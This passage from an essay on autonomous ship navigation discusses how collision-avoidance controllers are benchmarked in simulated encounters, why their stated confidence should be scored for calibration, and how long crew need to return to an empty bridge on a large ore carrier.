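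The code is more definite about disclosure after an accident. Ships should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of operations, including automated decision-making (9.10). Investigators can request this data, so they might find a probability in the log that the master never had a chance to see. Designers could avoid this by letting the operator open any logged figure that affected the controller's choice in real time. This should take little extra work, since the controller has already calculated the figure.

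### Benchmarks for manoeuvres

To obtain approval, a company has to show that its autonomous ship reaches the level of safety expected of a conventional one. Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and often inspect them for flag states, apply a similar principle. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) finds this principle in guidelines from DNV, Korean Register and Bureau Veritas. The paper points out that the principle is difficult to apply because human behaviour is hard to measure, so there is no clear baseline. Traditional analysis may also miss the risk that an autonomous ship will react to traffic in ways that confuse other crews.

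Equivalence can apply to the display as well as the steering. If a company's safety case assumes that operators will stop 70 per cent of bad manoeuvres, the safety claim depends partly on the display, which needs its own evidence.

Most controller testing takes place in simulators because there are far too many possible encounters to test at sea. *Generating Structured Set of Encounters* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2023) presents DNV's approach to producing a systematic set. Vasanthan and colleagues describe an automated framework in which one program sets up an encounter, a simulator runs it, and another program evaluates the result against the COLREGs and other rules. A search method then generates new encounters similar to those the controller handled badly.

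MARIN has built a test environment of this kind for defence organisations. *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026) lists the measures used as safe navigation, COLREG compliance and operational performance. The developers chose scenarios with the help of experienced seafarers and AIS data from two areas, then compared two collision-avoidance systems. They also examined whether the scores were specific and explainable enough to be useful. A follow-up project aims to turn the testbed into a framework for certification bodies.

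*Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (Marine Technology News, October 2026) reports that Robosys ran its navigation software there through 55 DNV benchmark scenarios, including head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more targets. Further tests added dense traffic, fishing vessels and navigation near the shore. MARIN produced performance scores, but the article does not give them. Despite its headline, the article describes the testbed as able to validate such systems only "once mature", so taking part does not amount to certification.

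None of these descriptions includes a score for the controller's stated confidence. In *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, Heistand and Payne (2025) developed a grading scheme, modelled on a teacher's rubric, to find out whether uncrewed vessels perform better on the water than they did with the previous software version. That purpose does not cover stated confidence either. A new version could steer as well as the old one and still be worse calibrated, for example if a change made the tracker understate its errors.

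Vasanthan and colleagues also discuss confidence, by which they mean the human tester's confidence in the controller. They argue that automatic scores are not enough, and that testers should also check individual cases and use their experience of accidents and known weaknesses. They base this on reasoning, not an experiment. A tester who has watched hundreds of runs may rightly trust a controller in general, and that judgement can help a flag state decide whether to approve the ship. But an operator can't use it to tell whether a particular turn is doubtful.

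### How to test the stated confidence

An independent tester may treat the controller as a black box, observing what it does without examining the software. The tester can still test the controller's confidence, because a probability on the screen can be observed just as a rudder order can. Before each manoeuvre, the test program could record the stated chance of passing at more than half a mile, then compare it with the outcome.

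Suppose testers run each of the 55 scenarios 100 times with random variations. Two controllers make identical manoeuvres but state different probabilities:

| | Controller X | Controller Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clear passes in 5,500 runs | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Stated chance of a clear pass | 99% in every run | 99% in 4,500 runs, 50% in 1,000 |
| Close passes after stating 99% | 550 | 45 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.05 |

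A benchmark that scored only the manoeuvres would rate the controllers equally, but an operator would be much better off with Y, which warned before 505 of the 550 close passes.

The test variations have to include sensor errors. Sitorus and colleagues describe the DNV scenario generator, in which the user specifies own ship's position, speed, course and heading, and the target's direction and relative speed. These settings define the encounter but not how accurately own ship measures it. With perfect data and a target that never turns, a controller could nearly always report 99 per cent confidence and be right. Testers should add errors, including some larger than the controller assumes, and let some targets change course. Some research simulators can already do both.

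DNV also publishes *SituationOutput*, a data format for the results of collision-avoidance tests. A shared format like this would be well suited to storing each stated probability with its outcome, and both could also go into the reporting template that IMO's working group is due to develop for the experience-building phase. A ship that met ten others a day would record about 300 encounters in the 30 days for which it should keep data. That is just enough to distinguish 87 per cent from 83, and only if the controller had stated 87 per cent every time. Pooling records from several ships would help. Japan's MEGURI 2040 project, for example, is running trials with four vessels, which at the same rate would record 1,200 encounters a month.

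Operators may misunderstand a confidence number even if it is well calibrated. The code's provision that remote operators should take an active part in validation, in "real-case scenarios", before the system gets its certificates (9.12) could cover this. A flag state could ask for those trials to include some bad proposals and measure whether operators stop them in time. It could repeat the trials when one centre takes on more ships, since the code gives adding a second ship as an example of a change that may call for a review of the approval.

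### An empty bridge on an ore carrier

One of the first uses of the code may be on a ship that still has a full crew. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports a concept study for a very large ore carrier owned by Polaris Shipping. Polaris is working with the classification society ABS, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and Avikus, which makes navigation software. The bridge would be empty only in defined low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. The crew would remain aboard, so under the code the master would too.

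The most important message for the person in charge would be the one calling them back to the bridge. The companies have not announced what that message would contain or how early it would come. They plan to measure crew response times in real operations and use them to set the conditions for leaving the bridge empty. This is the right place to start, because the response time determines how far ahead the controller must detect that its confidence is low.

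Suppose the ore carrier is making 14 knots and meets a ship coming the other way at 16. They close by half a mile a minute. An officer may need ten minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation, as the slowest of the surveyed captains did, and the ships will be 5 miles closer by then. If a ship this large must start its turn at a range of 4 miles, the controller has to call the officer at 9 miles. A drifting fishing boat that the radar first detects at 3 miles is 13 minutes away at 14 knots, so an officer who needs ten minutes would have less than three left to turn the ore carrier.

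Either the controller would therefore have to handle the fishing boat alone, or the bridge should not be empty where such boats are likely. Before leaving the bridge, the master needs to know which option the designers chose. For the oncoming ship, the briefing could begin in the call, while the officer is still on the stairs: "Ship ahead, 9 miles, closing. Its course is uncertain. Own ship turns to starboard in 10 minutes unless you stop it."
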